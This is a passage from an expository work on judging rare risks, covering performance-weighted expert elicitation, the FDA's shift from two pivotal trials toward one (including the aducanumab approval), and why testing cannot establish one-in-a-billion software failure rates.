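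The calibration score measures how far the actual pattern departs from the ideal. Write *s*₁ to *s*₄ for the shares of true values that fell in each range, and *p*₁ to *p*₄ for the ideal shares 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. The distance between them is

*I* = *s*₁ ln(*s*₁/*p*₁) + *s*₂ ln(*s*₂/*p*₂) + *s*₃ ln(*s*₃/*p*₃) + *s*₄ ln(*s*₄/*p*₄).

For *N* questions, the score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom is at least 2*NI*, which is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do this badly through bad luck. If an expert's 20 true values fall 5, 5, 5, 5 across the four ranges, each share is 0.25, so *I* = 2 × 0.25 × ln 5 + 2 × 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.45) = 0.511. Then 2*NI* = 40 × 0.511 = 20.4, and the score is about 0.0001. The score is this low because half of the true values lay outside ranges that should have contained 90% of them.

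| True values in each range, out of 20 | What the expert did | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | Matched the ideal | 1 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | Gave ranges that were a little too narrow | 0.62 |
| 3, 7, 7, 3 | Gave ranges that were clearly too narrow | 0.10 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | Was badly overconfident | 0.0001 |
| 0, 10, 10, 0 | Gave ranges that were too wide | 0.24 |

An expert could score well on calibration by giving honest but uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke adds an information score, which rises as the ranges get narrower. An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the information score, or zero if calibration falls below a cutoff. Information scores vary much less between experts than calibration scores do, so narrow ranges cannot make up for poor calibration. Two equally informative experts with calibration scores of 0.62 and 0.10 would get 86 and 14 percent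 of the weight. Analysts can choose the cutoff that gives the combined panel its best score on the test questions, which often leaves most of the experts with no weight.

### Whether the weights work

In 2008 Cooke and his colleague Louis Goossens reviewed 45 panels that had used the method, and found that performance weights usually scored better than equal weights. But they tested the weights on the same questions used to set them. Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, pointed out that this favours performance weights. He withheld one question at a time, set the weights using the rest and used them to predict the missing answer. He found no consistent advantage over equal weights on that test.

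Cooke replied that withholding single questions is biased the other way. Suppose that two experts each have the pattern 2, 8, 8, 2 and a score of 0.62, and that the first expert got the withheld question badly wrong while the second did not. Without that question, the first expert's pattern improves to 1, 8, 8, 2 and the score rises to 0.81, while the second's worsens to 2, 7, 8, 2 and the score falls to 0.55. The test then predicts the withheld question by giving nearly 50% more weight to the first expert, who got it badly wrong. This bias matters because most studies have only 10 or 20 questions.

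Later researchers withheld larger groups of questions. Justin Eggstaff, Thomas Mazzuchi and Shahram Sarkani did this in 2014 with nearly all the studies then available, and found that Cooke's weights did significantly better than equal ones. In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke analysed 33 newer studies, using 80 percent of the questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. Cooke's weights did better in 26 of the studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this lopsided would occur about once in 1,500 times.

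Colson and Cooke scored each method by multiplying its calibration by its information. Performance weights scored higher overall because their ranges were much narrower, with about twice the information of equal weights, although their calibration score on the withheld questions was about three-quarters as high. Equal weighting mixes all the experts' distributions, which produces wide ranges that usually contain the truth. Whether narrower ranges are worth the lost calibration depends on the decision. Someone choosing between two research projects may gain a lot from precision, while a regulator worried about understating a rare danger has reason to prefer ranges that are too wide.

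In 2021 Cooke, Deniz Marti and Mazzuchi tested a more basic assumption, that experts differ in skill and not just in luck. Using 530 experts' answers to 580 questions, they repeatedly shuffled the experts among panels at random. The real panels showed differences in performance that the shuffled ones almost never matched, so some experts are better at this than others. The result undermines the main justification for ignoring performance, though it does not settle how far to rely on a short test. Cooke co-wrote much of the evidence for his own method, but Clemen's objection led to stricter tests than the one he had criticised, and the method has mostly passed them.

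### From answerable questions to rare events

These tests use only questions that have since been answered, but panels of nuclear experts estimate frequencies that will probably never be observed, so their estimates cannot be checked against known answers. *The Quality of Experts' Probabilities Obtained Through Formal Elicitation Techniques* (Winkler, Hora and Baca, 1992) addressed how to judge such probabilities for the NRC's work on nuclear waste.

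Experts' skill on test questions probably carries over best to unanswered questions that resemble them. An engineer who gives good ranges for the pressure at which model containments burst can reasonably be trusted on a full-sized one, since the physics is related and her errors are of the same kind. Breaking a question into parts therefore has a further advantage, because some of the parts could be measured. But a good record on the parts does not reduce completeness uncertainty about the whole.

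It is harder to extend the result to tiny probabilities. Twenty questions that ask for an expert's 5th and 95th percentiles test whether her ordinary ranges are too narrow, but they provide almost no evidence about whether events she rates at 1 in 10,000 happen that often or 1 time in 100.

Even moderate overconfidence, which a short test can miss, changes the estimate. Suppose an engineer gives a median estimate of one pipe break in a million years and a 95th percentile of ten in a million. If her uncertainty is lognormal, the mean is about 2.7 in a million. If she should have put the 95th percentile at 30 in a million, the mean is about 8.5 in a million, about three times as high. An expert whose ranges are too narrow by this amount would typically get a pattern near 3, 7, 7, 3 on a 20-question test. That pattern scores 0.10, and analysts often reject an expert's calibration only when the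 score is below 0.05.

The NRC had its panels practise making estimates. It cited research showing that people who learn the outcomes of their predictions lose some of their biases. Weather forecasters get this feedback daily, but an engineer who estimates how molten fuel behaves may wait a whole career for one relevant accident. Practice on almanac questions is a poor substitute for that feedback.

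The value of testing experts on questions with known answers depends on the task. The NRC's staff also use expert judgment to assess faults that have just occurred at working plants, where operating data are too sparse for a meaningful estimate. They used to ask for opinions informally, but *Simplified Expert Elicitation Procedure for Risk Assessment of Operating Events* gives them a short documented procedure. The questions they ask are often close to what the experts see regularly, so a test on known answers would be informative. By contrast, the NRC expected the Department of Energy to rely on experts' subjective judgments to predict how a waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada would perform for thousands of years. The experts could be tested on groundwater flow or metal corrosion over a decade, but nobody has been scored on a prediction covering a thousand years.

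## Drug approval moves from two trials towards one, 1992–2026

Drug regulators can ask a company to run another trial, so they can often test what nuclear experts can only estimate. But trials take years, and patients with a fatal disease may die before the results arrive. Since 1992 the FDA has accepted quicker kinds of evidence for a growing share of new drugs. Congress has changed the definition of substantial evidence only once in that time, in 1997.

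### Approval on a surrogate

In December 1992, after years of pressure from people with AIDS, the FDA issued a rule creating accelerated approval, which lets it approve a drug for a serious illness based on a surrogate, a measure that stands in for an outcome patients care about. In a cancer trial, for example, researchers can check after a few months whether tumours have shrunk instead of waiting to see whether patients live longer. The surrogate must be "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then run a further trial to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if that trial fails.

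The FDA says that accelerated approvals still need substantial evidence, but that evidence concerns the surrogate, and the benefit to patients is predicted from it. If two excellent trials leave no doubt that a drug shrinks tumours, and experts think it 60 percent likely that such shrinkage prolongs life, then the chance that the drug prolongs life is about 60 percent. A third trial that measured only tumours would hardly raise it.

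Cancer specialists have used accelerated approval heavily. *An urgent call to raise the bar in oncology* lists 93 such approvals of cancer treatments between 1992 and 2017, 67 of them based on single-arm trials, in which every patient gets the drug. A single-arm trial can show that a drug shrinks tumours, because tumours rarely shrink much without treatment. It is a poor guide to whether the drug prolongs survival, because survival varies a great deal between patients.

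Confirmation can be slow or missing. *Comparison of treatment effect sizes from pivotal and postapproval trials* looked for later evidence on 90 uses of new drugs that the FDA had approved based on surrogate markers from 2005 to 2012. Only 34 could be compared, partly because some of the drugs had no published controlled study after approval.

### One trial plus confirmatory evidence

Congress loosened the two-trial expectation in the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997 by adding a sentence to the definition of substantial evidence. Under that sentence, the FDA may treat one adequate and well-controlled clinical investigation and confirmatory evidence as substantial evidence if it determines, "based on relevant science", that they are enough to establish effectiveness. The company can obtain the confirmatory evidence before or after the trial. Congress did not define "confirmatory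 evidence", and the word "may" leaves the choice to the agency.

The FDA gave examples in a 1998 guidance document and elaborated on them in drafts in 2019 and 2023. The 2019 draft discussed cases in which one trial could be the scientific and legal equivalent of two. In its notice for a revised draft, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), the FDA said it had dropped that discussion because it may have caused confusion. A company relying on one trial must also provide confirmatory evidence, however good the trial.

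### How common single-trial approvals became

Several studies have counted the trials behind FDA approvals. *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval* used the agency's documents to compare approvals from 1995–1997, 2005–2007 and 2015–2017. It counted each approved use of a new drug separately and had complete information on 293 uses. Nicholas Downing and colleagues, in *Clinical Trial Evidence Supporting FDA Approval of Novel Therapeutic Agents, 2005–2012* (2014), examined 448 pivotal trials of 188 drugs for 206 uses. *Participation of the elderly, women, and minorities in pivotal trials* counted trials for 92 uses approved from 2011 to 2013, though its main subject was who had enrolled in them.

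*Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Narayan, Irvin and colleagues, 2026) provides the newest figures, covering 2016 to 2024. It counts the trials in the FDA's approval packages and closely related studies that the agency cited in its reasons for approval.

| Years of approval | What the researchers counted | Share resting on one trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–1997 | Uses of new drugs | 19% |
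| 2005–2007 | Uses of new drugs | 40% |
| 2005–2012 | Uses of new drugs | 37% |
| 2011–2013 | Uses of new drugs | 45% |
| 2015–2017 | Uses of new drugs | 47% |
| 2021 | New drugs, with closely related studies included | 76.5% |
| 2024 | New drugs, with closely related studies included | 69.4% |

The rise from 19 to 47 percent is the most reliable part of the table, because one study measured all three periods in the same way. The later figures aren't directly comparable. Counting related studies should make single-trial approvals look rarer, so the counting rule probably doesn't explain the jump.

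Some of the other results from Narayan and colleagues look less sound. They report that the average number of trials per approval in 2023 falls from 2.49 to 1.85 without one diabetes drug, which had nine trials. But the FDA approved 55 new drugs that year, so removing one should lower the average by only about 0.1. The reported drop is probably larger because drugs with many registered studies were counted many times, since the statistical tests treat more than 6,000 studies as separate data points. The percentages in the table don't seem to have this problem.

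In cancer, a second trial has become rare. *Association between control group therapy and magnitude of clinical benefit* covers 164 approvals for solid tumours from 2012 to 2021 that were backed by randomised trials, and 158 of them rested on a single trial. However, almost three-quarters were for new uses of drugs already on sale, and the earlier trials of those drugs also provide some evidence.

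### Aducanumab

American law does not specify what proportion of a drug's trials must succeed. According to *Regulators, Pivotal Clinical Trials, and Drug Regulation in the Age of COVID-19*, about half the trials that companies submitted for 12 antidepressants between 1987 and 2004 were negative, and the FDA could in theory approve a drug on two positive trials regardless of the results of the others. Aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, had one positive trial and one negative trial.

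Aducanumab is an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, ran two nearly identical trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, each with more than 1,600 patients in the early stages of the disease. Patients received a high dose, a low dose or a placebo for 18 months, and clinicians rated their memory and daily functioning on an 18-point scale. In March 2019 Biogen stopped both trials because an interim analysis predicted that neither would succeed.

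Seven months later the company announced that a larger dataset had changed the result. In EMERGE, patients on the high dose had declined 22 percent less than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on the scale. In ENGAGE, the high-dose group had done slightly worse than the placebo group. The FDA's clinical reviewers found EMERGE persuasive and thought that ENGAGE had failed partly because fewer of its patients received the full high dose for long enough. The agency's statistical reviewer saw no good reason to accept one trial and discount the other. A useless drug has about a 5 percent chance of succeeding in at least one of two trials, twice its chance in a single trial.

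In November 2020 the FDA put four questions to a vote of its outside advisers, mostly neurologists and statisticians.

| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does EMERGE, viewed on its own, provide strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does a small earlier trial provide supporting evidence? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the biology of the disease? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
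| Taking everything together, is it reasonable to treat EMERGE as the primary evidence of effectiveness? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

On June 7, 2021, the FDA approved the drug anyway, through accelerated approval, using the reduction in amyloid as the surrogate. It gave Biogen until 2030 to complete a confirmatory trial. FDA staff had told the advisory committee that the agency was not using amyloid as a surrogate, so the committee never voted on that basis for approval. Committee members Joel Perlmutter, David Knopman and Aaron Kesselheim resigned. Kesselheim, a professor at Harvard Medical School, called it probably the worst approval decision in recent American history.

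The FDA's leaders and the advisers disagreed about what the evidence had to show. The agency held that the standard required substantial evidence of an effect on the surrogate and good reason to think that the surrogate predicted benefit. Aducanumab had removed amyloid in both trials, and more at higher doses. The critics thought the weak point was the link between amyloid and benefit. Earlier drugs aimed at amyloid had failed to help patients, and in ENGAGE the high dose had cleared amyloid without slowing the disease. They also objected that the FDA had turned to the surrogate only after the trials gave no clear answer on patients' symptoms.

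Brain scans showed swelling or small bleeds in about 41 percent of patients on the high dose of aducanumab, against 10 percent on placebo, although many had no symptoms. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, decided in 2022 to pay for the drug only for patients in clinical trials, and few doctors prescribed it. In January 2024 Biogen said it would stop selling the drug and end the confirmatory trial, so that trial will not show whether the drug worked. The company attributed the decision to its priorities, not to concerns about safety or effectiveness.

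Lecanemab, a related antibody that also clears amyloid, later slowed decline by 0.45 points on the same scale in a single large trial. This result makes the FDA's view of amyloid look more reasonable than it did in 2021, but it doesn't establish that aducanumab helped anyone. Doctors still disagree about whether patients would notice a difference of that size.

### Safety problems after approval

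Effectiveness trials also supply much of what regulators know about a drug's safety. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010* (2017), Downing and colleagues followed 222 new drugs for a median of 11.7 years after approval. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent warning on an American drug label) and public safety communications from the FDA.

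They found 123 such events, affecting 71 of the drugs, or 32 percent. The events were three market withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings and 59 safety communications. Half of the affected drugs had their first event within about four years of approval. Events were more common among drugs with accelerated approval.

The study measures regulators' actions, not how many patients were harmed. A new warning may concern a rare effect that leaves the drug well worth taking, and a drug that few people use may never receive one. The 32 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of the share of approvals that were mistakes, but it is better evidence that trials before approval routinely miss safety problems.

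Dropping a trial makes a rare side effect easier to miss. Two trials that each treat 1,500 patients have about a 5 percent chance of missing a side effect that occurs in one patient in 1,000, while one such trial has about a 22 percent chance. In *FDA Signals Greater Flexibility for Single-Trial Drug Approvals* (2026), the law firm King & Spalding warns companies that proving effectiveness with one trial may not mean running only one, since the FDA can still ask for a larger or longer study to assess safety.

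### The 2026 default

In February 2026 Martin Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, who ran its centre for vaccines and other biological products, announced that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the agency's new default. They argued that two trials made sense when companies had little idea how the substances they tested worked, but that researchers can now often trace a drug's effect from its target in the body, through intermediate changes, to the patient. By their figures a pivotal trial costs $30 million to $150 million, so cutting one would save money and years. Reviewers would also have more time to examine the remaining trial, including whether its control group received a treatment that American doctors still use.

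Their example was imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 based on blood counts. Its effect on deaths later appeared in national cancer statistics. But they chose imatinib with hindsight, and it is an unusually good drug. Aducanumab also had a clear effect on its biological target.

The strength of their argument depends on how much the confirmatory evidence adds. With the usual error rate and 90 percent power, an effective drug is 36 times as likely to pass a trial as a useless one. To replace a second trial, the evidence would need to distinguish effective drugs from useless ones about that well. Suppose 95 percent of effective drugs and half of useless ones reach their biological target. An effective drug is then only about twice as likely to reach it. If 30 percent of candidates work, 6.1 percent of the drugs that pass one trial are useless. Evidence that a drug reaches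 its target would cut that share to 3.3 percent, while a second trial would cut it to 0.18 percent. Strong results in closely related diseases, or a single trial with an overwhelming result, might do much better than the target evidence.

The FDA had approved drugs on one trial before, but companies had needed to persuade it that one was enough. Under the policy in the article, review teams would instead have to justify asking for two, even for common diseases, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026). Prasad and Makary expected the change to matter because people tend to stick with defaults. They kept the right to require a second trial where a drug's mechanism is vague or the trial has a flaw.

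### Treatments for a handful of patients

On February 23, five days after the article appeared, the FDA issued a draft on therapies for diseases so rare that a conventional trial is impossible. It concentrates on gene editing and RNA-based drugs designed to correct a specific genetic fault. Under this "plausible mechanism" framework, a company would need to:

- identify the abnormality that causes the disease
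- design a therapy that acts on it or on its immediate effects
- know how the disease progresses in untreated patients
- confirm that the therapy reached or edited its target
- show that patients improved.

The first study in humans could also be the pivotal one, with records of untreated patients as the comparison. The FDA would expect companies to keep collecting data after approval. The agency presents this approach as a way to meet the existing standard, not a new standard, and its 1970 rules already allowed some comparisons with past records. If every untreated child with a condition dies by the age of two, ten treated children alive at five are strong evidence. They would be much weaker evidence if a third of untreated patients lived to five, because doctors might have picked the healthiest patients for treatment.

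### The revised draft guidance

In June the FDA gave more detail on the one-trial approach, describing two ways to qualify. A company can combine an ordinary well-run trial with strong confirmatory evidence, generally from controlled trials of the same drug in a related disease or of similar drugs. Without such evidence, the company needs a "highly persuasive" trial, and the early studies that justified running it may then suffice as confirmation. Such a trial typically measures something like death or irreversible harm and gives consistent results across different outcomes and patient groups.

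Under the draft, the FDA may ask for a stricter error rate where a drug seemed unlikely to work, and may accept a looser one for a rare or fatal disease with no good treatment. It justifies the looser rate by weighing the risk of approving an ineffective drug against the risk of delaying an effective one. The FDA also says that two trials of different design can be more convincing than two identical ones, because identical trials may share a flaw.

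The FDA says that a trial that rules out a meaningful effect could cast doubt on positive trials unless there is "a clear and compelling explanation" for the difference. The dispute over ENGAGE was largely about whether Biogen had such an explanation, so this wording would not have settled it.

The FDA says that the draft applies the statutory standard without altering it. The wording is still in force, both Congress's 1962 test of what qualified experts could fairly and responsibly conclude and the sentence added in 1997. But a company that once expected to need two successful trials may now need one or, for some diseases, only a few treated patients and records of untreated ones. If the standard is a level of confidence, better knowledge of the biology can justify requiring fewer trials. If the FDA drops the second trial without better biological knowledge, experts are drawing the same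 conclusion from weaker evidence. Trial counts can't distinguish these cases, because they don't show how often one-trial approvals turn out to be wrong.

### Objections and changes of leadership

*Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) collected reactions from former officials. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, thought the factors Prasad and Makary listed were reasonable and noted that over half of approvals already rested on one trial plus supporting evidence. He wanted more detail than a short article could give. Peter Pitts, a former associate commissioner, asked what data the decision was based on and whether anyone else had been consulted. He also worried that unpredictable rules would put off investors, and noted that one trial could lead to rejection sooner. Richard Pazdur, who had long led the FDA's cancer work, told *The Wall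 Street Journal* that the change and the way it became public had contributed to his departure.

Steinbrook (2026), in *Outrage of the Month*, objected on behalf of the consumer group Public Citizen that an opinion article is neither guidance nor regulation, and that the article cited no evidence for the "surge" in drug development it predicted. He also accused the FDA of inconsistency. In March 2026 it approved a new use of leucovorin, a form of folate, on published case reports and a literature review, although it had refused about 20 rare-disease drugs in eight months.

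The FDA invited comments on the June draft until September 22, 2026, which addresses part of the complaint about process. The agency appears not to have issued a final version yet, so the 1998 guidance has not been replaced.

Neither of the officials who announced the default still holds a leadership post at the FDA. News of Prasad's departure came in March, and Makary resigned in May. Kyle Diamantas, a lawyer who had been the agency's top food official, became acting commissioner. In November the White House withdrew its nominee for the permanent post, Heidi Overton, and two weeks later the administration named Sara Brenner, a physician and former deputy commissioner, as the next acting commissioner, according to CBS News' *Trump administration names Dr. Sara Brenner, an RFK Jr. ally*. Diamantas's resignation takes effect on December 4, according to BioSpace's *Sara Brenner to lead FDA again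 as Diamantas prepares to step down*. Michael Davis is now the permanent head of the FDA's drug centre, according to National Law Review's *Tell Me What You Want, What You Really, Really Want*.

In November, the agency was still promising flexibility on rare diseases and issued another draft on individualised gene editing. Legal 500's *FDA Signals A “Fit-for-Purpose” Era For Rare Disease Developers* (2026) describes a conference that month where several leaders in the field asked for rules that would outlast the current administration. The one-trial default gives them little assurance because it rests on an article and a draft, and a new commissioner could restore the two-trial expectation without going back to Congress.

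## Why one in a billion cannot be shown by testing, 1993–2026

A trial of a few thousand patients will usually show within a few years that a drug works well, but a failure that strikes an airplane once in a billion flight hours will almost certainly not appear in any test its maker could finish. In 1993, two pairs of researchers worked out how far short testing falls. Butler and Finelli, NASA researchers, examined software that controls machines such as aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Littlewood and Strigini asked more broadly, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, what anyone could claim about a complex system before it had seen long service.

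### Three billion hours without a failure

Software does not wear out. Its faults are present from the start, and they cause failures when the program receives inputs that trigger them. Butler and Finelli assumed that each input has the same small probability *p* of causing a failure. If the program handles *K* inputs an hour, its chance of running for *t* hours without failing is (1 − *p*)^(*Kt*), which is very close to e^(−λ*t*), where λ = *Kp* is the failure rate per hour. A flight-control program that reads its sensors ten times a second handles 36,000 inputs an hour. At a rate of one failure per billion hours, it would fail on one input in 36 trillion.

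Suppose the program runs for *T* hours without failing. A high failure rate would have made such a clean record unlikely, so engineers look for the rate at which its probability is only 5 percent:

e^(−λ*T*) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 ÷ *T*, or about 3/*T*.

If a system runs for *T* hours without failing, the 95 percent upper limit on its failure rate is 3/*T* per hour, because a higher rate would have had at least a 95 percent chance of producing a failure in that time. Lowering the limit to one in a billion per hour takes 3 billion failure-free hours. The table gives the figures for a fleet of 1,000 airplanes that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

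| Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet to fly them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (major) | 300,000 | About 5 weeks |
| 1 in 10 million (hazardous) | 30 million | 10 years |
| 1 in a billion (catastrophic) | 3 billion | 1,000 years |

A program that only just met the limit would probably not pass, because it would have a 95 percent chance of failing at least once in 3 billion hours. To have a 90 percent chance of passing, it would need a failure rate about 28 times lower than the limit.

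### Faster tests and fewer faults

Simulation can shorten the time that testing takes. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument and acknowledged that cheap, fast computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. A simulator running 100 times faster than real time on each of 10,000 computers would get through 3 billion hours in about four months. But the simulator has to present flying conditions in realistic proportions, and there has to be a way to recognise wrong answers. Suppose one flight in 10 million meets a combination of ice and sensor faults that the designers never considered, and the program always fails in those conditions. If the same designers built the simulator, it may never generate that combination. The program would then pass even though its failure rate on one-hour flights was 100 times the limit.

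Some systems are easier to test because they seldom have to act. Butler and Finelli considered programs that met a limit of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour mission, with each test taking a tenth of a second. They calculated that testers could expect to wait about 16 months for the first failure if the program handled one input a day, and over a million years if it handled ten inputs a second. A reactor's emergency shutdown system resembles the first program, and flight controls resemble the second.

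Testers repair the faults they find, so they could try to extrapolate from the improvement. One experimental program failed on 98 percent of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08 percent after its sixth. Butler and Finelli extended that trend and found that the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach a failure probability of one in a billion over ten hours. Finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. Even this estimate assumes that the trend continues far beyond the data and that no repair introduces a new fault.

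Further testing improves reliability less and less because the faults that cause failures most often are found and fixed first. Littlewood and Strigini described a command-and-control system whose total test time grew almost twelvefold between its 40th and 130th failures, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

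### What prior belief has to supply

Littlewood and Strigini preferred to treat the failure rate as something about which an observer has a degree of belief, which the test then revises. They began with an observer who considers every rate equally plausible. After *T* hours without a failure, this observer's belief about λ has the density *T*e^(−λ*T*). Averaging the chance of surviving another *t* hours over that belief gives

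∫ e^(−λ*t*) *T*e^(−λ*T*) dλ = *T* / (*T* + *t*), with the integral running from zero to infinity.

When the failure-free test time *t* equals the future operating time *T*, the probability of surviving *T* is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and an even chance of lasting a billion more hours requires a billion failure-free hours first. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the program has a 99 percent chance of surviving a ten-hour flight but about one chance in 300,000 of surviving the 300 million hours that a successful fleet might fly.

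Littlewood and Strigini admitted that this starting point was rather unrealistic. An observer who treats all failure rates as equally plausible gives most of the weight to terrible programs, and real engineers know something about how the program was built. So they also asked what an engineer would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that a program had an even chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, the engineer had to put that chance at 46 percent before the test, so the test raised it by only four points.

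### How hardware reaches the number

Nobody tests a complete hydraulic or electrical system for a billion hours either. Engineers measure how often the parts fail and multiply the probabilities. Suppose a power supply fails once in 50,000 hours. If a laboratory runs 100 of them for 10,000 hours each, or about 14 months, it will see around 20 failures, enough for a fair estimate of the rate. Two independent supplies would then both fail in the same hour about once in 2.5 billion hours.

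As with the two hydraulic systems described earlier, multiplying the failure probabilities would be invalid if the parts shared even one cause of failure. Butler and Finelli considered independence a reasonable assumption for physical failures if engineers house and power the parts separately and shield them from their surroundings, but they did not claim that anyone could prove it.

The one-in-a-billion figure calculated for hardware also assumes that the design is right. It covers only parts breaking and leaves out design errors, which every copy of a part shares. Knight and Leveson, two American computer scientists, mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triplicated system. Littlewood and Strigini rejected the advice to build the same functions in hardware instead of software, because an equally complicated circuit can hide equally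 subtle mistakes.

### Writing the program three times

Programmers can try to imitate duplicated hardware through N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program. The airplane runs the versions side by side and follows the majority. Testing can establish a failure rate of one input in a million. If three versions each have that rate and fail independently, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion, or about once in 90 million hours at one input a second. Butler and Finelli showed that without assuming independence, the same measurements are compatible with any probability of failure from zero to about one in 100 per hour.

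In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. They gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, the same specification for a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked separately and produced 27 programs, each of which had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared their outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

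Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But on 1,255 of the million tests, two or more programs failed together, about ten times as often as their individual failure rates would imply if they failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed together. Four programmers had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not after a computer rounds the numbers. More than one had forgotten that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Programs from one university failed on the same tests as programs from the other, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

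Versions of a program can fail together even when their programmers share no habits or textbooks, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard, each version gets a tenth of the hard ones wrong, and no version fails on an easy one. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. If failures were independent across all inputs, two versions would fail together on one input in a million. They actually fail together on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of inputs, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often, even though neither programmer's mistakes influenced the other's.

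Knight and Leveson limited their claim to the problem they had studied. Their programs were 327 to 1,004 lines long, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. They concluded that the technique might work less well than the theory predicted, not that it was useless, and other experiments supported them. Some advocates of the technique attacked the work, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused those critics of making inaccurate statements about it.

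A better experiment could not establish the one-in-a-billion figure. Butler and Finelli imagined software versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. If the versions failed independently, they would fail together only about once in 10 billion hours. Testers who ran them for 100 years would probably see no joint failure and could wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

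The Airbus A310 made more modest use of two programs, in the system that moves its wing slats and flaps. If their outputs differ by more than a set amount, the system disconnects and backup procedures take over. This catches many errors, but not those that both programs make. The technique is attracting interest again because language models have reduced the cost of writing programs, which was a major obstacle, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The versions' failures are still not independent, and this problem could well be worse if one model writes every version.

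### Development assurance in place of a rate

The committee that wrote the aviation software standard looked for a way to set numerical error rates but gave up. Littlewood and Strigini quote its explanation, which was that nobody yet had a method of estimating such rates that was trustworthy enough for certification. The standard, whose current edition is DO-178C (2011), instead prescribes development assurance. The worse the effect a software error could have, the more objectives the developer must meet in planning, reviewing, testing and documenting the program.

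| Level | Worst effect of an error | Objectives | How thoroughly tests must exercise the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition shown to change the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision taken both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement run |
| D | Minor | 26 | No requirement |

A program might raise the spoilers, the panels that reduce a wing's lift after landing, if the wheels are on the ground and the throttles are at idle. At level C, one test with both conditions true is enough to run the instruction that raises them. Level B also requires a test in which the spoilers stay down. Level A requires three cases: both conditions true, only the wheels condition false, and only the throttle condition false. Testers at every level also check the program against its requirements, and at levels A to C developers must be able to trace each piece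 of code to the requirement that calls for it. If the requirement omits a third condition that it should have included, the program could still pass all these tests.

The permitted frequency of the matching failure condition is 10,000 times lower at level A than at level C, while the standard adds nine objectives. The number of objectives understates the extra work, because level A requires people other than the developers to check many more of the results. But nobody has shown that this work makes software fail 10,000 times less often. Littlewood and Strigini objected in 1993 that regulators demanded a very low failure probability and then, because nobody could prove it, accepted an insufficient method. Some readers called their account a caricature.

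Their objection can be stated numerically. If a method has succeeded on all *n* programs so far, and we start with no opinion about how reliable it is, the chance that it succeeds on the next program is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After 20 successes out of 20, the chance of failure on the next program is nearly 5 percent. Even this estimate is generous, because nobody can yet know that the first 20 programs met a limit of one in a billion.

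A mathematical proof can cover every input at once, so it avoids sampling. But it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description can be wrong. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that proof tools had improved but that nobody recorded how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

By then, some engineers were citing the 1993 argument to defend the standard, saying that regulators are right not to ask for a number nobody can demonstrate. Others thought that attaching probabilities to design errors wasted money and encouraged self-deception. Littlewood and Strigini disagreed with both groups, because deciding which practices work better already requires comparing how often their products fail. They suggested treating good practice as evidence that a program has no dangerous fault. Suppose an engineer is 90 percent sure of that from the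 way a program was built. If any fault would cause a failure about once in 10,000 hours, then 30,000 hours of testing without a failure raise her confidence above 99 percent. If it would cause one about once in 10 million hours, the same test leaves her confidence at about 90 percent. For rare faults, her confidence therefore depends almost entirely on her original judgment, and no one has measured how often such judgments are right.

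Software reliability can be quantified when the target is less demanding. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that engineers can do this only in some cases, so standards are unlikely to require it, and a company that merely follows the standard may miss chances to reduce risk. A 1991 draft guide from British nuclear inspectors did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. By the 3/*T* rule, about 30,000 demands without a failure would support that figure. A plant that needs more protection has to get it from a separate system.

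### Machine learning in the cockpit

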